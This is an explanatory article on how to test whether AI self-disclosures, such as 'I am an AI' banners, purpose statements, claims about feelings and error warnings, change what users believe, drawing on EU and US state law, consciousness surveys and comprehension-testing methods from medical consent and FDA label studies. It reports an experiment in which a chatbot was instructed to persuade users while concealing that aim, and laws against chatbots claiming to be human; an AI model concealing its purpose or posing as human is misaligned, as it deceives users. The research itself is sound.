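# Measuring whether what an AI says about itself changes what users believe about it

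## What AI systems say about themselves, and the steps from statement to belief

AI self-disclosure is any statement that an AI system, or the product around it, makes to users about the system. Examples include a banner reading "I am an AI" and a chatbot's reply when asked whether it has feelings. The European Union and twelve US states have passed laws requiring some of these statements, mostly disclosure that the user is talking to a machine. Such statements are supposed to affect what people believe, and researchers can test whether they do, using methods largely from psychology and survey research.

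A person who talks every evening to a companion chatbot, a program built for continuing, friendly conversation, might see the line "I am an AI" at the top of her screen. If a researcher asks what is written there, she repeats it correctly. If the researcher then asks whether the chatbot cares about her, she says it does. She has not misread the line, and her two answers don't contradict each other. The line identifies the source of the messages. To conclude from it that the chatbot doesn't care about her, she would also have to believe that no AI can care, and the line doesn't give her that belief.

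### Four kinds of disclosure

The banner in this example is an identity disclosure, which states that the user is dealing with an AI and not a person. A purpose disclosure states what the operator has set the AI up to do, as when a campaign's chatbot opens by saying it has been instructed to win support for a policy. A mind disclosure is about feelings, consciousness, understanding or other mental capacities ("I do not have emotions"). A limits disclosure warns that the AI can be wrong, is uncertain or lacks some ability, as in the small print under many chat boxes warning that the assistant can make mistakes.

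These statements depend on different kinds of facts. An operator knows whether its product is an AI and what instructions it gave the product. Researchers can measure how often a system gets things wrong. Informed people disagree about whether an AI has anything like feelings, so a mind disclosure is by far the hardest of the four to word truthfully.

A single notice can contain more than one kind of disclosure. The New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), a bill on companion chatbots, would have required a two-sentence notice, either spoken or written in bold capitals of at least sixteen-point type. One sentence was an identity disclosure, stating that the companion is a computer program and not a human being. The other was a mind disclosure, stating that it is "unable to feel human emotion". A test of the whole notice could show that it changed beliefs without showing which sentence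 was responsible.

AI self-disclosure is a system telling a user about itself. The term can mislead because psychologists use "self-disclosure" for a person revealing private things about themselves, and much research on chatbots keeps that sense. In that research, a user who tells a chatbot about a divorce is self-disclosing.

### Seeing a mind in a program

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. People do it with pets, cars and the weather. Mind attribution is narrower: it is how far a person credits a particular AI with particular mental capacities. Someone may think a chatbot remembers and plans while thinking it incapable of pain, so a single score for "humanlike" can hide a good deal. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants or feels. It develops through childhood,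 and adults use it in nearly every conversation, including conversations with machines. (Some researchers also test whether language models have this ability, which is a separate matter.)

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, an early example of a program that people responded to as if it had a mind. It picked out keywords in a typed sentence and used fixed rules to turn the sentence into a reply. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist and might respond to a remark about the user's mother with a request to hear more about the family. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, began typing to it and after a few exchanges asked him to leave the room.

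An identity disclosure could not have told her anything new. The story is good evidence that people may confide in a program even when they know what it is, but weaker evidence about what she believed. She may have felt that ELIZA understood her, or she may just not have wanted her employer to read what she typed. Her request is consistent with both explanations, and only a further question or a better-designed situation could have distinguished them.

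### From shown to used

A disclosure has to pass several steps before it makes a difference to anyone. The table gives a kind of measure suited to each.

| Step | What has happened | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | The notice appeared on the screen or in the audio | Product logs, screenshots, inspection of the interface |
| Noticed | The user paid attention to it | Eye tracking, or a question immediately afterwards |
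| Remembered | The user can recall it later | A recall check, which asks whether people remember having seen it |
| Understood | The user can explain what it means and apply it to a new case | Explanations in the user's own words, questions about unfamiliar situations |
| Believed | The user takes it to be true | Questions about the AI itself, put both to people who saw the notice and to people who did not |
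| Used | The belief makes a difference to what the user expects or does | Predictions, choices, reliance on the AI's answers |

Each step can fail for its own reasons, so success at one is not evidence of success at the next. An app's logs may record that a banner loaded on every visit, even though users stopped looking at the banner weeks ago. A nine-year-old can repeat the words "artificial intelligence" without knowing what they rule out. The woman with the companion chatbot might understand a notice that the chatbot has no feelings, but disbelieve the notice because she concludes that the company's lawyers wrote it. A student who sincerely accepts that a chatbot makes mistakes may still copy its answer because checking takes time.

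*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2026 that shows one step from statement to belief can happen without the next. In the experiment, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. A randomly chosen control group saw no disclosure. A second group saw a prominent "AI-generated" label on a card before the chat and in a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

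Of the people who saw only the label, 97.8% correctly recalled it afterwards, so a company that checked only recall would have judged the label a success. Yet their support for the policy rose by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 12.6 points in the control group. The label probably failed to reduce the shift because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 to 99% said so. Among people who also read the instructions, support moved by only 6.3 points. Disclosing the AI's purpose therefore reduced the shift, while disclosing its identity alone had not. The card combined the aim, the method and the concealment, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered.

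In the same data, 29.5% of the control arm said they remembered a label they had never seen. Some people evidently answer recall questions by inferring what must have been there, so a high recall score overstates how many noticed the label.

A user can fail at one step and still succeed at a later one. She may forget a notice but keep the belief it gave her, so a failed recall check does not show that the disclosure failed. A correct belief also does not show that the disclosure worked, since nearly everyone in this experiment had the correct belief without it. Only a comparison with a control arm can separate what a notice taught people from what they already knew.

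### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". They must receive this information "in a clear and distinguishable manner" by the first interaction at the latest. The paragraph requires no other disclosure. Amendments in 2026 gave providers of existing systems until 2 December to comply with the separate duty to mark AI-generated content, but did not delay the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

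According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, the required notice is meant to let people make informed decisions, avoid relying on the system too much and calibrate their trust. These aims concern the last step, what people do, but the working definitions cover only earlier steps. Information counts as clear if it is noticeable, easy to understand and accessible. A sentence buried in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a vague reference to an "assistant" or a bare statement that the system uses large language models. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, including AI companions and systems that children use, though researchers disagree about whether such reminders help or harm.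 For children, the guidelines also advise giving the information gradually so that they retain it, which concerns the step of remembering.

"Noticeable" and "easy to understand" describe the notice, so a designer can judge them without asking users what they understood. Article 50 doesn't require providers to test the notice on users, and the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, leaves them to decide how to comply with the duty to inform.

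Users' beliefs do matter to the exception, which lets providers omit the notice where the artificial nature of the interaction is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Under the guidelines, a provider relying on the exception is expected to demonstrate this. Even a finding that 98% of unwarned users knew they were talking to an AI would probably not suffice for a chatbot open to the public, because the exception is limited to cases with almost no doubt left. It also does not apply where children or other vulnerable people may be among the users and the interaction is less obvious to them. Oddly, evidence about users' beliefs can help excuse a provider from giving notice but has no defined role in judging whether a notice worked.

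Beyond identity, the guidelines add only that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, should disclose the person they act for. This comes close to disclosing a purpose, but a user who knows whom an agent works for may still not know what it is instructed to achieve.

### What American states require

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve state laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require clear and conspicuous disclosure that the user is communicating with an AI, but the details differ.

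New York's version is the simplest. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), an operator must notify users at the beginning of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The notice must state that the user "is not communicating with a human". The enacted section omits the Assembly bill's sentence about human emotion. The banner shown to the woman who thinks her chatbot cares about her would therefore fully satisfy the law, provided it were conspicuous and reappeared every three hours.

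The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires operators to notify adults that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise believe it was. Operators must always notify users they know to be minors, and must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, using "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the statute does not require them to measure what users believe about the chatbot.

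Washington's law addresses a different problem, that a chatbot may contradict its own disclosure notice. According to Mayer Brown (2026), operators must repeat the notice every three hours, or every hour for minors, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or otherwise conflicting with the notice. This removes a reason for users to disbelieve the notice, but it still regulates what the system says. Oregon's law covers claims about the machine's mind as well as its identity. Where an operator has reason to think a user is a minor, the Oregon Legislature requires reasonable measures against statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe they are interacting with another natural person. Examples include explicit claims to be "sentient or human" and simulated emotional dependence on the user.

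New York has since gone further than any of these for minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes the policy analyst Justine Gluck, who sees the law as a move by states beyond basic disclosures to regulating how chatbots are designed. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars companion chatbots from giving minors outputs that suggest the chatbot is human, is alive, "experiences human emotions" or has a personal relationship with the user. It separately bars features that would deceive minors about the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". The earlier duty to give notice every three hours remains in place.

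This statute stands apart because it defines "deceptive" to cover outputs with "the capacity or tendency to deceive" minors, expressly including "credulous and unthinking" ones. A conspicuous banner is therefore not a defence by itself, because liability depends on what a young user would be likely to conclude from the whole exchange. Of the rules described here, this one comes closest to addressing what users believe, and it covers the subject matter of a mind disclosure as well as identity. It still doesn't require operators to run tests, and it sets no method for establishing a tendency to deceive. Gluck also notes that several of its categories are broad or undefined. But with civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, both the attorney general and an operator facing a claim would have a use for evidence of what minors believe after talking to the chatbot.

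## Deciding what users should believe after a disclosure

The target belief is what users should believe after a disclosure. An attorney general who accuses a chatbot's operator of deceiving minors has to say what those minors should have believed, and a company that wants to know whether its notice works has to answer the same question about its users. Researchers need to write down the target belief before the test, because afterwards they can present almost any change in people's answers as a success.

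A usable target belief is one proposition about one system, with a rule for deciding which answers count as right. "Users should understand what AI is" doesn't specify a proposition, a system or a rule. A usable alternative is "Users should believe that the assistant they have just used is a computer program", which makes one claim about one system, and the operator knows the right answer.

### One proposition about one system

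The notice in the New York Assembly bill would need two target beliefs, one about identity and one about emotion. A disclosure about one subject can also change what users believe about another. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, which compares how people judge animals and AI, reports that people perceive more consciousness in a chatbot when it uses phrases such as "I might be wrong". A designer who adds that phrase to make users more careful may also lead some of them to think the chatbot has an inner life. A test plan should therefore list the beliefs that should stay the same as well as those that should change.

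The target has to name a system because people carry beliefs over from one AI product to another. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser. The participants had used other conversational AI but not Copilot, and they relied on their existing beliefs about language models and internet search. The paper also reviews earlier experiments, which found that people tend to see AI agents as a single intelligence even when they have evidence to the contrary. Someone who has just used Copilot may therefore answer a survey question about "AI" with ChatGPT in mind. Asking about "the assistant you used today" is safer, and a further question about a different assistant would show whether the disclosure also changed beliefs about products it did not describe.

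### Settled and measurable claims

"This is a machine" is an easy target belief because the operator knows whether it is true and researchers can count the users who get it right. If human staff sometimes take over a chat, researchers have to specify which messages the belief covers. The greater difficulty is that users may already hold the belief, as nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment did, and so learn almost nothing from an identity disclosure.

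A target belief such as "It is wrong about one time in five on this kind of question" takes more work to set, because somebody has to measure the error rate. Suppose a company puts 200 tax questions to its assistant and an accountant marks 40 answers wrong. The measured rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14.5% to 25.5%, so this test can't show that a user who guesses 17% is wrong. The target should state the kind of question, the version of the system, what counts as wrong and how close a guess must be.

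Researchers should also score each person separately. Suppose an assistant is wrong 20% of the time. If half the users think it is never wrong and the other half think it is wrong 40% of the time, their average guess is exactly right, but every user is off by 20 percentage points.

An experiment on advice-taking shows how the choice of system can change what users should believe. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, told 410 US adults that ChatGPT was advising them on which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. The advice really came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time. A participant who concluded that ChatGPT got nearly four in ten questions wrong would have judged the advice accurately but learned nothing about ChatGPT. This did not matter for an experiment about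 trust, but it would in a test of a limits disclosure.

### What people believe about AI feelings

There is no agreed standard for judging the claim that an AI has no feelings. Scientists have not settled on a theory of consciousness even for humans, and Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that the question of whether AI systems can be conscious cannot yet be answered in its direct form. Some theorists hold that consciousness depends on being a living organism, which would rule out current AI. Others readily accept that machines could be conscious. Schwitzgebel's book *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes how Stanislas Dehaene, the leading advocate of one of the main scientific theories, argued with two collaborators in 2017 that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious. Still, according to Comșa, most experts think current systems are probably not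 conscious and are less sure about future ones.

The public's view of AI consciousness depends heavily on how researchers ask about it. In 2024 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published a 2023 survey of 300 US adults. According to the University of Waterloo's announcement, two-thirds thought ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness, and people who used it more were more likely to think so. Colombatto concluded in the announcement that AI consciousness "is already a reality" for most of the public.

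The figures support a much weaker claim. Participants rated ChatGPT from 1 (clearly has no conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly has them). A third chose 1, and the two-thirds includes everyone else, even someone who chose 2. When Colombatto and colleagues used the same scale in the summer of 2024, 57% chose a number above 1, but the median answer was 6. It is also unclear whether a 20 means a one-in-five chance of consciousness or a faint form of it. "Some degree" is a low threshold too. Comșa cites a 2023 study in which most participants attributed at least that much consciousness to a robot vacuum cleaner.

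Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked for probabilities instead. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They defined "subjective experience" as any first-person experience of the world, including perceptions as well as feelings such as pleasure and pain.

| Chance that AI systems have subjective experience | AI researchers (median) | US public (median) |
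|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |

The average answers for 2024, 12% for researchers and 16% for the public, were much higher than the medians because a minority in each group thought experience fairly likely. The forecasts show why a target belief needs a date, because someone can consistently think that today's chatbots feel nothing and that chatbots in 2100 will probably feel something.

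These results are a poor guide to the right answer. AI researchers know how the systems work, but most have no special training in consciousness, and both groups judged the systems of 2024, which were far less capable than today's. The definition also covers more than feelings, so a survey about consciousness can't simply be treated as a survey about feelings. The philosopher Peters (2026) points out in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* that a person can experience a white wall without finding it pleasant or unpleasant.

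### Why a lower score is not always a better one

AI companies publicly disagree about whether AIs are conscious or have moral status, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its Claude models have moral status, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (October 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. People outside the companies disagree too. In May 2026, the biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that Claude may be conscious, according to ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026).

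Users encounter this disagreement in AI products. In March 2026, Comșa found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered "Are you conscious?" with a plain no, as many models do, while Claude was one of the few popular models to treat the question as unresolved. Neither reply can serve as the standard of correctness, because developers train their models how to respond. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle*, an essay on Anthropic's interviews with Claude about its well-being, compares the interviews to a pastry chef asking his croissant whether it is flaky.

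A researcher who counts every drop in the feelings users attribute to a chatbot as an improvement is assuming, as Suleyman does, that chatbots feel nothing and the ideal score is therefore zero. New York's new statute on minors reflects the same view, since it refers to a chatbot's "non-sentient nature". But if Anthropic is right to be uncertain, a user who is completely sure that Claude feels nothing is overconfident, and a disclosure that made her so sure has left her understanding somewhat worse.

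One case for lower scores does not depend on who is right about AI consciousness. Suleyman, in *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (2025), calls the debate over whether AI can be conscious a distraction. He worries that people will believe in the illusion and campaign for AI rights. In an essay that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Suleyman urges developers to keep "markers of consciousness" in AI to a minimum. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) adds that giving AI systems protections on the grounds that they are conscious could make it harder to intervene when a chatbot is harming its users.

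These are reasonable grounds for wanting people to attribute less to chatbots, but they concern the consequences of a belief rather than its truth. A test based on them measures whether users have adopted a safer belief, and its results should be reported that way because the safer belief might be false. Mistaken denial also has risks. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) counts the suffering of AI systems among the major risks, alongside human disempowerment.

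### Scoring a belief about an open question

When a claim is disputed, researchers can state which answer they are assuming and report that their results hold only if it is right. They can also choose as the target a belief about the evidence, such as "scientists have not established whether this chatbot has feelings", which can be checked against the views of specialists even though the underlying question cannot be answered. Or they can set a target range for users' credence (how confident they are that the claim is true, from 0 to 100%) and count answers above or below that range as misses.

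Suppose users start with an average credence of 60% that a chatbot has feelings. They read a message saying the question is open, and the average falls to 5%. The message worked well if the aim was to lower their credence, but it looks more like a failure if the aim was uncertainty, because people who leaned towards thinking the chatbot has feelings are now nearly sure it doesn't, and the message gave them no evidence for that. Perhaps they took "open question" as a company's polite denial.

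Still, 5% equals the public's median in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues and exceeds the AI researchers' median. With a target range of 10% to 50%, the average started 10 points too high and finished 5 points too low. With a range of 1% to 20%, it finished inside the range. A researcher who picked the range after seeing the data could therefore report either that users ended up too low or that they ended up on target.

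The average also doesn't show how many people are uncertain. It would be 5% if everyone answered 5%, but also if 95 people in 100 answered 0% and the other five answered 100%, in which case nobody would be uncertain. The useful figure is the share of people whose answers fall within the range, compared with the same share in the control arm.

Asking users what they think the evidence shows would help to explain the fall. If most now think scientists have shown that the chatbot has no feelings, they misunderstood the message. If they think scientists have not settled the matter but personally find feelings unlikely, they understood it, and the 5% is their own judgement. A user who began at 5% might make the opposite mistake, taking "scientists don't know" as a hint that the chatbot does have feelings, and move to 60%.

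A more informative disclosure would make it clearer what users should believe. Comșa drafts an answer to "Are you conscious?" which says that a model's fluency is not a trustworthy sign of consciousness, that scientists do not agree on whether a complex AI could ever be conscious, and that most experts think current language-based systems are not. A user who reads this and gives today's chatbot a 5% chance of being conscious has taken in both the uncertainty and the majority view. Comșa prefers such an answer to blunt denial, which conveys a certainty that the science does not support, but acknowledges that the answer's effect on users is unknown.

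### Belief, make-believe and figures of speech

People who say a chatbot has feelings may not believe it, although the argument so far rests on the assumption that they do. A woman who says her companion chatbot cares about her may well believe it, but she may also be enjoying a fiction, using "cares" to mean "replies kindly", or remembering how last night's conversation felt.

Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that could lead someone to say that a chatbot is conscious. Some involve no belief. A company may imply that its product has feelings to sell it, which Peters calls strategic pretence. His example is Replika, a companion chatbot whose makers advertise it as an "empathetic friend" but state on a help page that it is not sentient. A survey respondent may give the answer that seems expected (conformist affirmation), and a member of a fan forum may say it out of loyalty to the group (allegiance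 affirmation).

In imaginative affirmation, people imagine that the chatbot is conscious, much as they do with a cartoon character, and can do so while believing it is not. In acceptance, they go further and decide to act as if the chatbot were conscious, perhaps as a precaution, without judging that it is. In in-between belief, a person sincerely states a view, but their automatic reactions contradict it.

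The remaining four attitudes are full beliefs, and they differ in how the believer responds to evidence. An unbiased believer changes her mind when she gets good evidence against the belief, while a biased believer explains that evidence away. The last two are delusions, which withstand overwhelming evidence and damage the person's life. In the more extreme kind, the belief becomes part of something fantastical, such as the conviction that the AI is a god.

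These distinctions change what a test result means. A well-supported mind disclosure should change what an unbiased believer thinks. It cannot correct a user who is only imagining that the chatbot cares, because she has no false belief. If she stops saying that it cares, the disclosure may only have spoiled the pretence. Someone who is polite to a chatbot as a precaution could fully accept an agnostic disclosure and behave exactly as before.

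Figures of speech are probably a large source of error in measuring what users believe. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* notes that people can predict ChatGPT's replies by treating it as a helpful assistant with beliefs and goals. Some philosophers take that as a reason to think the beliefs are real, but a user can make these predictions without thinking so. A systematic review described in *The Embodied Hijack* found that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems while acknowledging that the systems lack them. A user's agreement with "ChatGPT wants to help me" is therefore weak evidence that they believe it, and rating scales that average many such items can have the same problem.

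A disclosure could completely correct a user's belief about a chatbot without changing their passing feelings toward it. Peters observes that a user may sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious and still feel guilty after insulting it. Comșa likens the impression of a mind to an illusion that can persist after someone has rejected it.

Peters's analysis is conceptual and includes no data on how common each attitude is, so we can't use it to tell how many of the 57% who chose a number above 1 believed that ChatGPT might be conscious. Follow-up questions could begin to distinguish these attitudes. The wordings below are examples that researchers would need to test in interviews before relying on them.

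| What the answer might express | A question to identify it |
|---|---|
| Belief | "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that the chatbot you used today really has experiences that feel good or bad to it?" |
| Belief about the evidence | "Have scientists established that this chatbot has feelings, established that it does not, or not established either?" |
| Figure of speech | "You said that it wants to help you. Did you mean that literally, or was it a convenient way to describe what it does?" |
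| Make-believe | "Do you ever imagine that it has feelings while you chat, even if you think it has none?" |
| Passing feeling | "Did it ever feel as if someone was there? Thinking about it now, do you believe someone was?" |
| Acceptance | "Do you treat it as if it had feelings, just in case?" |

The belief question should come first, since the others might suggest an answer to it. It also needs a separate "I don't know" option, because some people choose 50% to mean that they have no idea. Researchers can pay people for correct answers to discourage them from giving answers just because they seem expected or loyal. They can do this for the question about what scientists have established, but not for the belief question, because nobody can check answers to that one.

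## Testing whether people noticed and understood the disclosure

Researchers test whether users understood a disclosure separately from whether they believed it, and the questions differ mostly in wording. They can measure belief by asking "Can the assistant be wrong?" and comprehension by asking "According to the message, can the assistant be wrong?" A user who thinks the company is just being modest can still answer the second question correctly.

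People can't understand a disclosure they didn't notice, and some experiments don't check whether they noticed it. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), 52 mostly young and highly educated respondents rated their trust in AI answers that came with disclaimers. The paper concludes that disclaimers are ineffective even for such people, but it did not measure whether anyone noticed or read them.

Requiring people to click on a notice doesn't show that they read or understood it either. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 669 writers had to acknowledge a pop-up about AI's effects on their writing, once before editing an AI-written paragraph and again before choosing which version they preferred. Some of the pop-ups warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect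 on how often writers edited the paragraph, and the paper infers that ignorance probably doesn't explain why writers accept AI's distortions. That inference holds only if the writers read and understood the warnings, and their clicks show only that the pop-ups appeared and were dismissed.

### From repeating the words to applying them

The table gives one example of each common type of test item for the notice "I am an AI and can make mistakes", ordered from weakest to strongest.

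| Type of item | Example | How someone could pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | "What messages about the assistant do you remember seeing?" | Repeating the sentence as a memorised phrase |
| Recognition | "Which of these appeared on the screen?", followed by the real message, three invented ones, "none of these" and "I don't know" | Choosing the real message because other chatbots have one like it |
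| True or false | "According to the message, the assistant's answers are always right." | Guessing, or picking "false" because of the word "always" |
| Own words | "How would you explain this message to a friend who has never used a chatbot?" | Swapping in synonyms, as in "It's a robot and it might slip up" |
| Scenario | "Maya asks the assistant when a bridge opened. It gives a date at once and sounds certain. According to the message, is the date sure to be right, or might it be wrong? Why do you say that?" | Answering "it might be wrong" out of a general distrust of computers |

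Recognition questions are easier to answer than free-recall questions, but they lead some people to report notices that never appeared. Researchers can correct for this with the answers of a control group that saw no notice. Suppose 60% of the people who were shown a notice say they saw it, and 30% of the control group say the same. If people who missed the notice say yes as often as the control group does, the share who really noticed it is (60 − 30) / (100 − 30), or about 43%. The correction is smaller when nearly everyone recalls the notice. In the British experiment where people recalled a label that changed nothing, the same 30% control rate would lower recall only from 97.8% to about 97%.

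Another weakness of true-or-false items is that people may already know the answer. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. About 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Most people would therefore get the true-or-false item right without reading the notice. Researchers can check for this by giving a control group the same statement without the words "according to the message".

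Clinicians call the own-words method "teach-back". They ask a patient to explain an instruction without giving them a list of answers to choose from. The method still needs a follow-up question, such as "What kind of mistakes?", because people can paraphrase a notice fluently and still misunderstand it. In a survey by Kelley and colleagues, some people trusted AI because it draws on the whole internet. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about whether they check its output, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Someone with that habit could explain the notice well and still assume that mistakes are easy to spot.

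The scenario about Maya tests for that assumption, since nothing about the date looks wrong. But a person who distrusts everything a computer produces would also pass, so the test needs a second scenario, in which Omar decides that an answer must be wrong because an AI wrote it. Respondents are asked whether his conclusion follows from the message, and the correct answer is no. A person who gets both scenarios right has understood that the assistant is fallible but not useless. The words "I am an AI" need a separate scenario, perhaps one in which Maya believes that an employee typed the reply.

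### How much the type of question matters

Researchers who run medical trials must explain the risks and procedures to people before they join, and many have tested how much those people understood. aidsmap's *HIV vaccine trials* describes how Lindegger and colleagues (2006) used four methods to assess understanding among the same 59 South Africans, most of them potential participants in vaccine trials. When participants rated themselves, 86% understood well enough. The figure was 82% on a true-or-false checklist, 69% when they explained the trial as if to a friend, and 67% when they responded to scenarios.

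One participant did well enough on the checklist items about placebos, which contain no active ingredient, but then said they could not tell a placebo from the vaccine and thought that "both protect". Someone who joined a trial believing this might take risks with HIV they would otherwise avoid.

Guessing probably explains much of why people score higher on closed questions than on open ones. In *Comparison of Closed-Ended, Open-Ended, and Perceived Informed Consent Comprehension Measures*, MacQueen, Chen and colleagues (2014) read a consent form for an imaginary trial of an HIV-prevention pill to 80 women in Tanzania. Half of the women, chosen at random, then judged 39 statements true or false and scored 32.4 on average. The other half answered open questions covering the same 39 points and scored 23.8 on average.

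If the women in the true-or-false group knew K of the 39 points and guessed the rest, getting half of those right, then K + (39 − K)/2 = 32.4, so K is 25.8. On that assumption, guessing explains 6.6 of the 8.6-point difference.

The open questions may also have made understanding look worse than it was. The women were asked a single question, with a few prompts, to cover all eight of the trial's benefits, and they mentioned 3.6 on average. A woman who named free condoms and HIV testing may have known the other six but not thought to list them. This is less of a problem for an AI notice that makes only two claims. Self-ratings were the least informative measure. Women in both groups rated more than 33 of the 39 points as easy to understand, even though one group could describe only 24.

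Chan, Silberman and colleagues (2025), in *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, found a much larger gap between knowing facts and applying them. At a children's hospital in Toronto, 175 patients and caregivers read or watched an explanation of a research registry and answered 12 true-or-false questions. They answered about 90% of the 11 factual questions correctly, but about 35% of them correctly answered the remaining question of whether they themselves were eligible to take part.

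Random guessing would have produced 50%, so many people must have drawn the wrong conclusion rather than merely lacked the information. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would explain a study to them unless they qualified for it. This is only one question, and its wording may have misled them. But a limits disclosure could easily have the same problem. A user may know that AI makes mistakes but not consider that the answer she is reading could be one.

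Scenarios and open questions take longer to ask and score, so a researcher may not want to use them for everything. Mbogua, Mebrahtu and colleagues (2012), in *Training trial staff in the use of a mixed method assessment*, warn that true-or-false forms probably measure only memory. They describe a tool that uses true-or-false questions for simple concepts and open scenarios for complex ones. A test of the AI notice could likewise use a closed question about the AI's identity and open scenarios about its mistakes.

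### How drug regulators test a label

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes requires companies to test the label of a non-prescription drug, because buyers have to use the drug safely without a doctor's help. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends a method that would suit AI notices well. A company first lists the messages people need to understand and ranks them by the harm a misunderstanding could cause. Before the main study, it sets a comprehension target for each of the most important messages, tries out draft labels on small groups, and revises them.

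Participants may look at the label while they answer, so the study tests understanding and not memory. Consent researchers usually test memory. In the systematic review *The reality of informed consent*, all but one of the questionnaires tested what participants could remember. For an AI notice, the better choice depends on the product. If the notice is a banner that stays on the screen, participants should be able to look at it again, as users can. If it appears once and vanishes, the study should test memory, because users can't look at the notice again.

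The FDA prefers scenario questions, such as whether a pregnant woman called Sally may take the drug. Because a person has an even chance of guessing "okay" or "not okay" correctly, the interviewer also asks why. Other advice from the agency carries over almost directly to AI:

- A leading question gives away the answer. Asking whether Joe was right to stop taking a drug and see his doctor about a rash suggests that he was. It is better to describe the rash and ask what Joe should do. Likewise, "Maya checked the answer because AI can be wrong. Was that sensible?" would teach participants what the notice means.
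- People who don't know the answer tend to pick whichever option sounds responsible. On a drug questionnaire that is "talk to a doctor". In a test of an AI notice it would be "check another source", so that question should be open.
- Every list of answers should include "I don't know", and no question should contain information that helps with a later one.

The FDA also wants each study to include people with limited literacy and to report their results separately. Researchers have to measure participants' reading ability with a short test, because years of schooling don't reliably show how well someone reads.

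In 2018 the agency applied the method to its own label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* describes interviews with 710 people, including opioid users, their friends and relatives, and teenagers. Of these, 237 had low literacy. Each participant read the label, talked through what they would do if a friend overdosed, and then answered questions about scenarios. The FDA set a threshold in advance for each of eight main messages. A message passed if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who understood it reached the threshold. The table shows four of the eight messages.

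| Message | Threshold | Everyone (95% interval) | Normal literacy | Low literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a dose | 85% | 98.2% (96.9–99.0) | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| The drug treats opioid overdose | 80% | 96.5% (94.9–97.7) | 98.1% | 93.2% |
| Call 911 immediately | 90% | 90.3% (87.9–92.4) | 94.7% | 81.4% |
| Check, give a dose and call 911 | 85% | 81.1% (78.0–83.9) | 87.9% | 67.5% |

Six of the eight messages passed, but "Call 911 immediately", which the FDA considered the most important, failed. It would have passed if the agency had interviewed only people with normal literacy, whose interval ran from 92.3% to 96.6%. A company that tests its AI notice only on well-educated volunteers could similarly miss that other users don't understand it.

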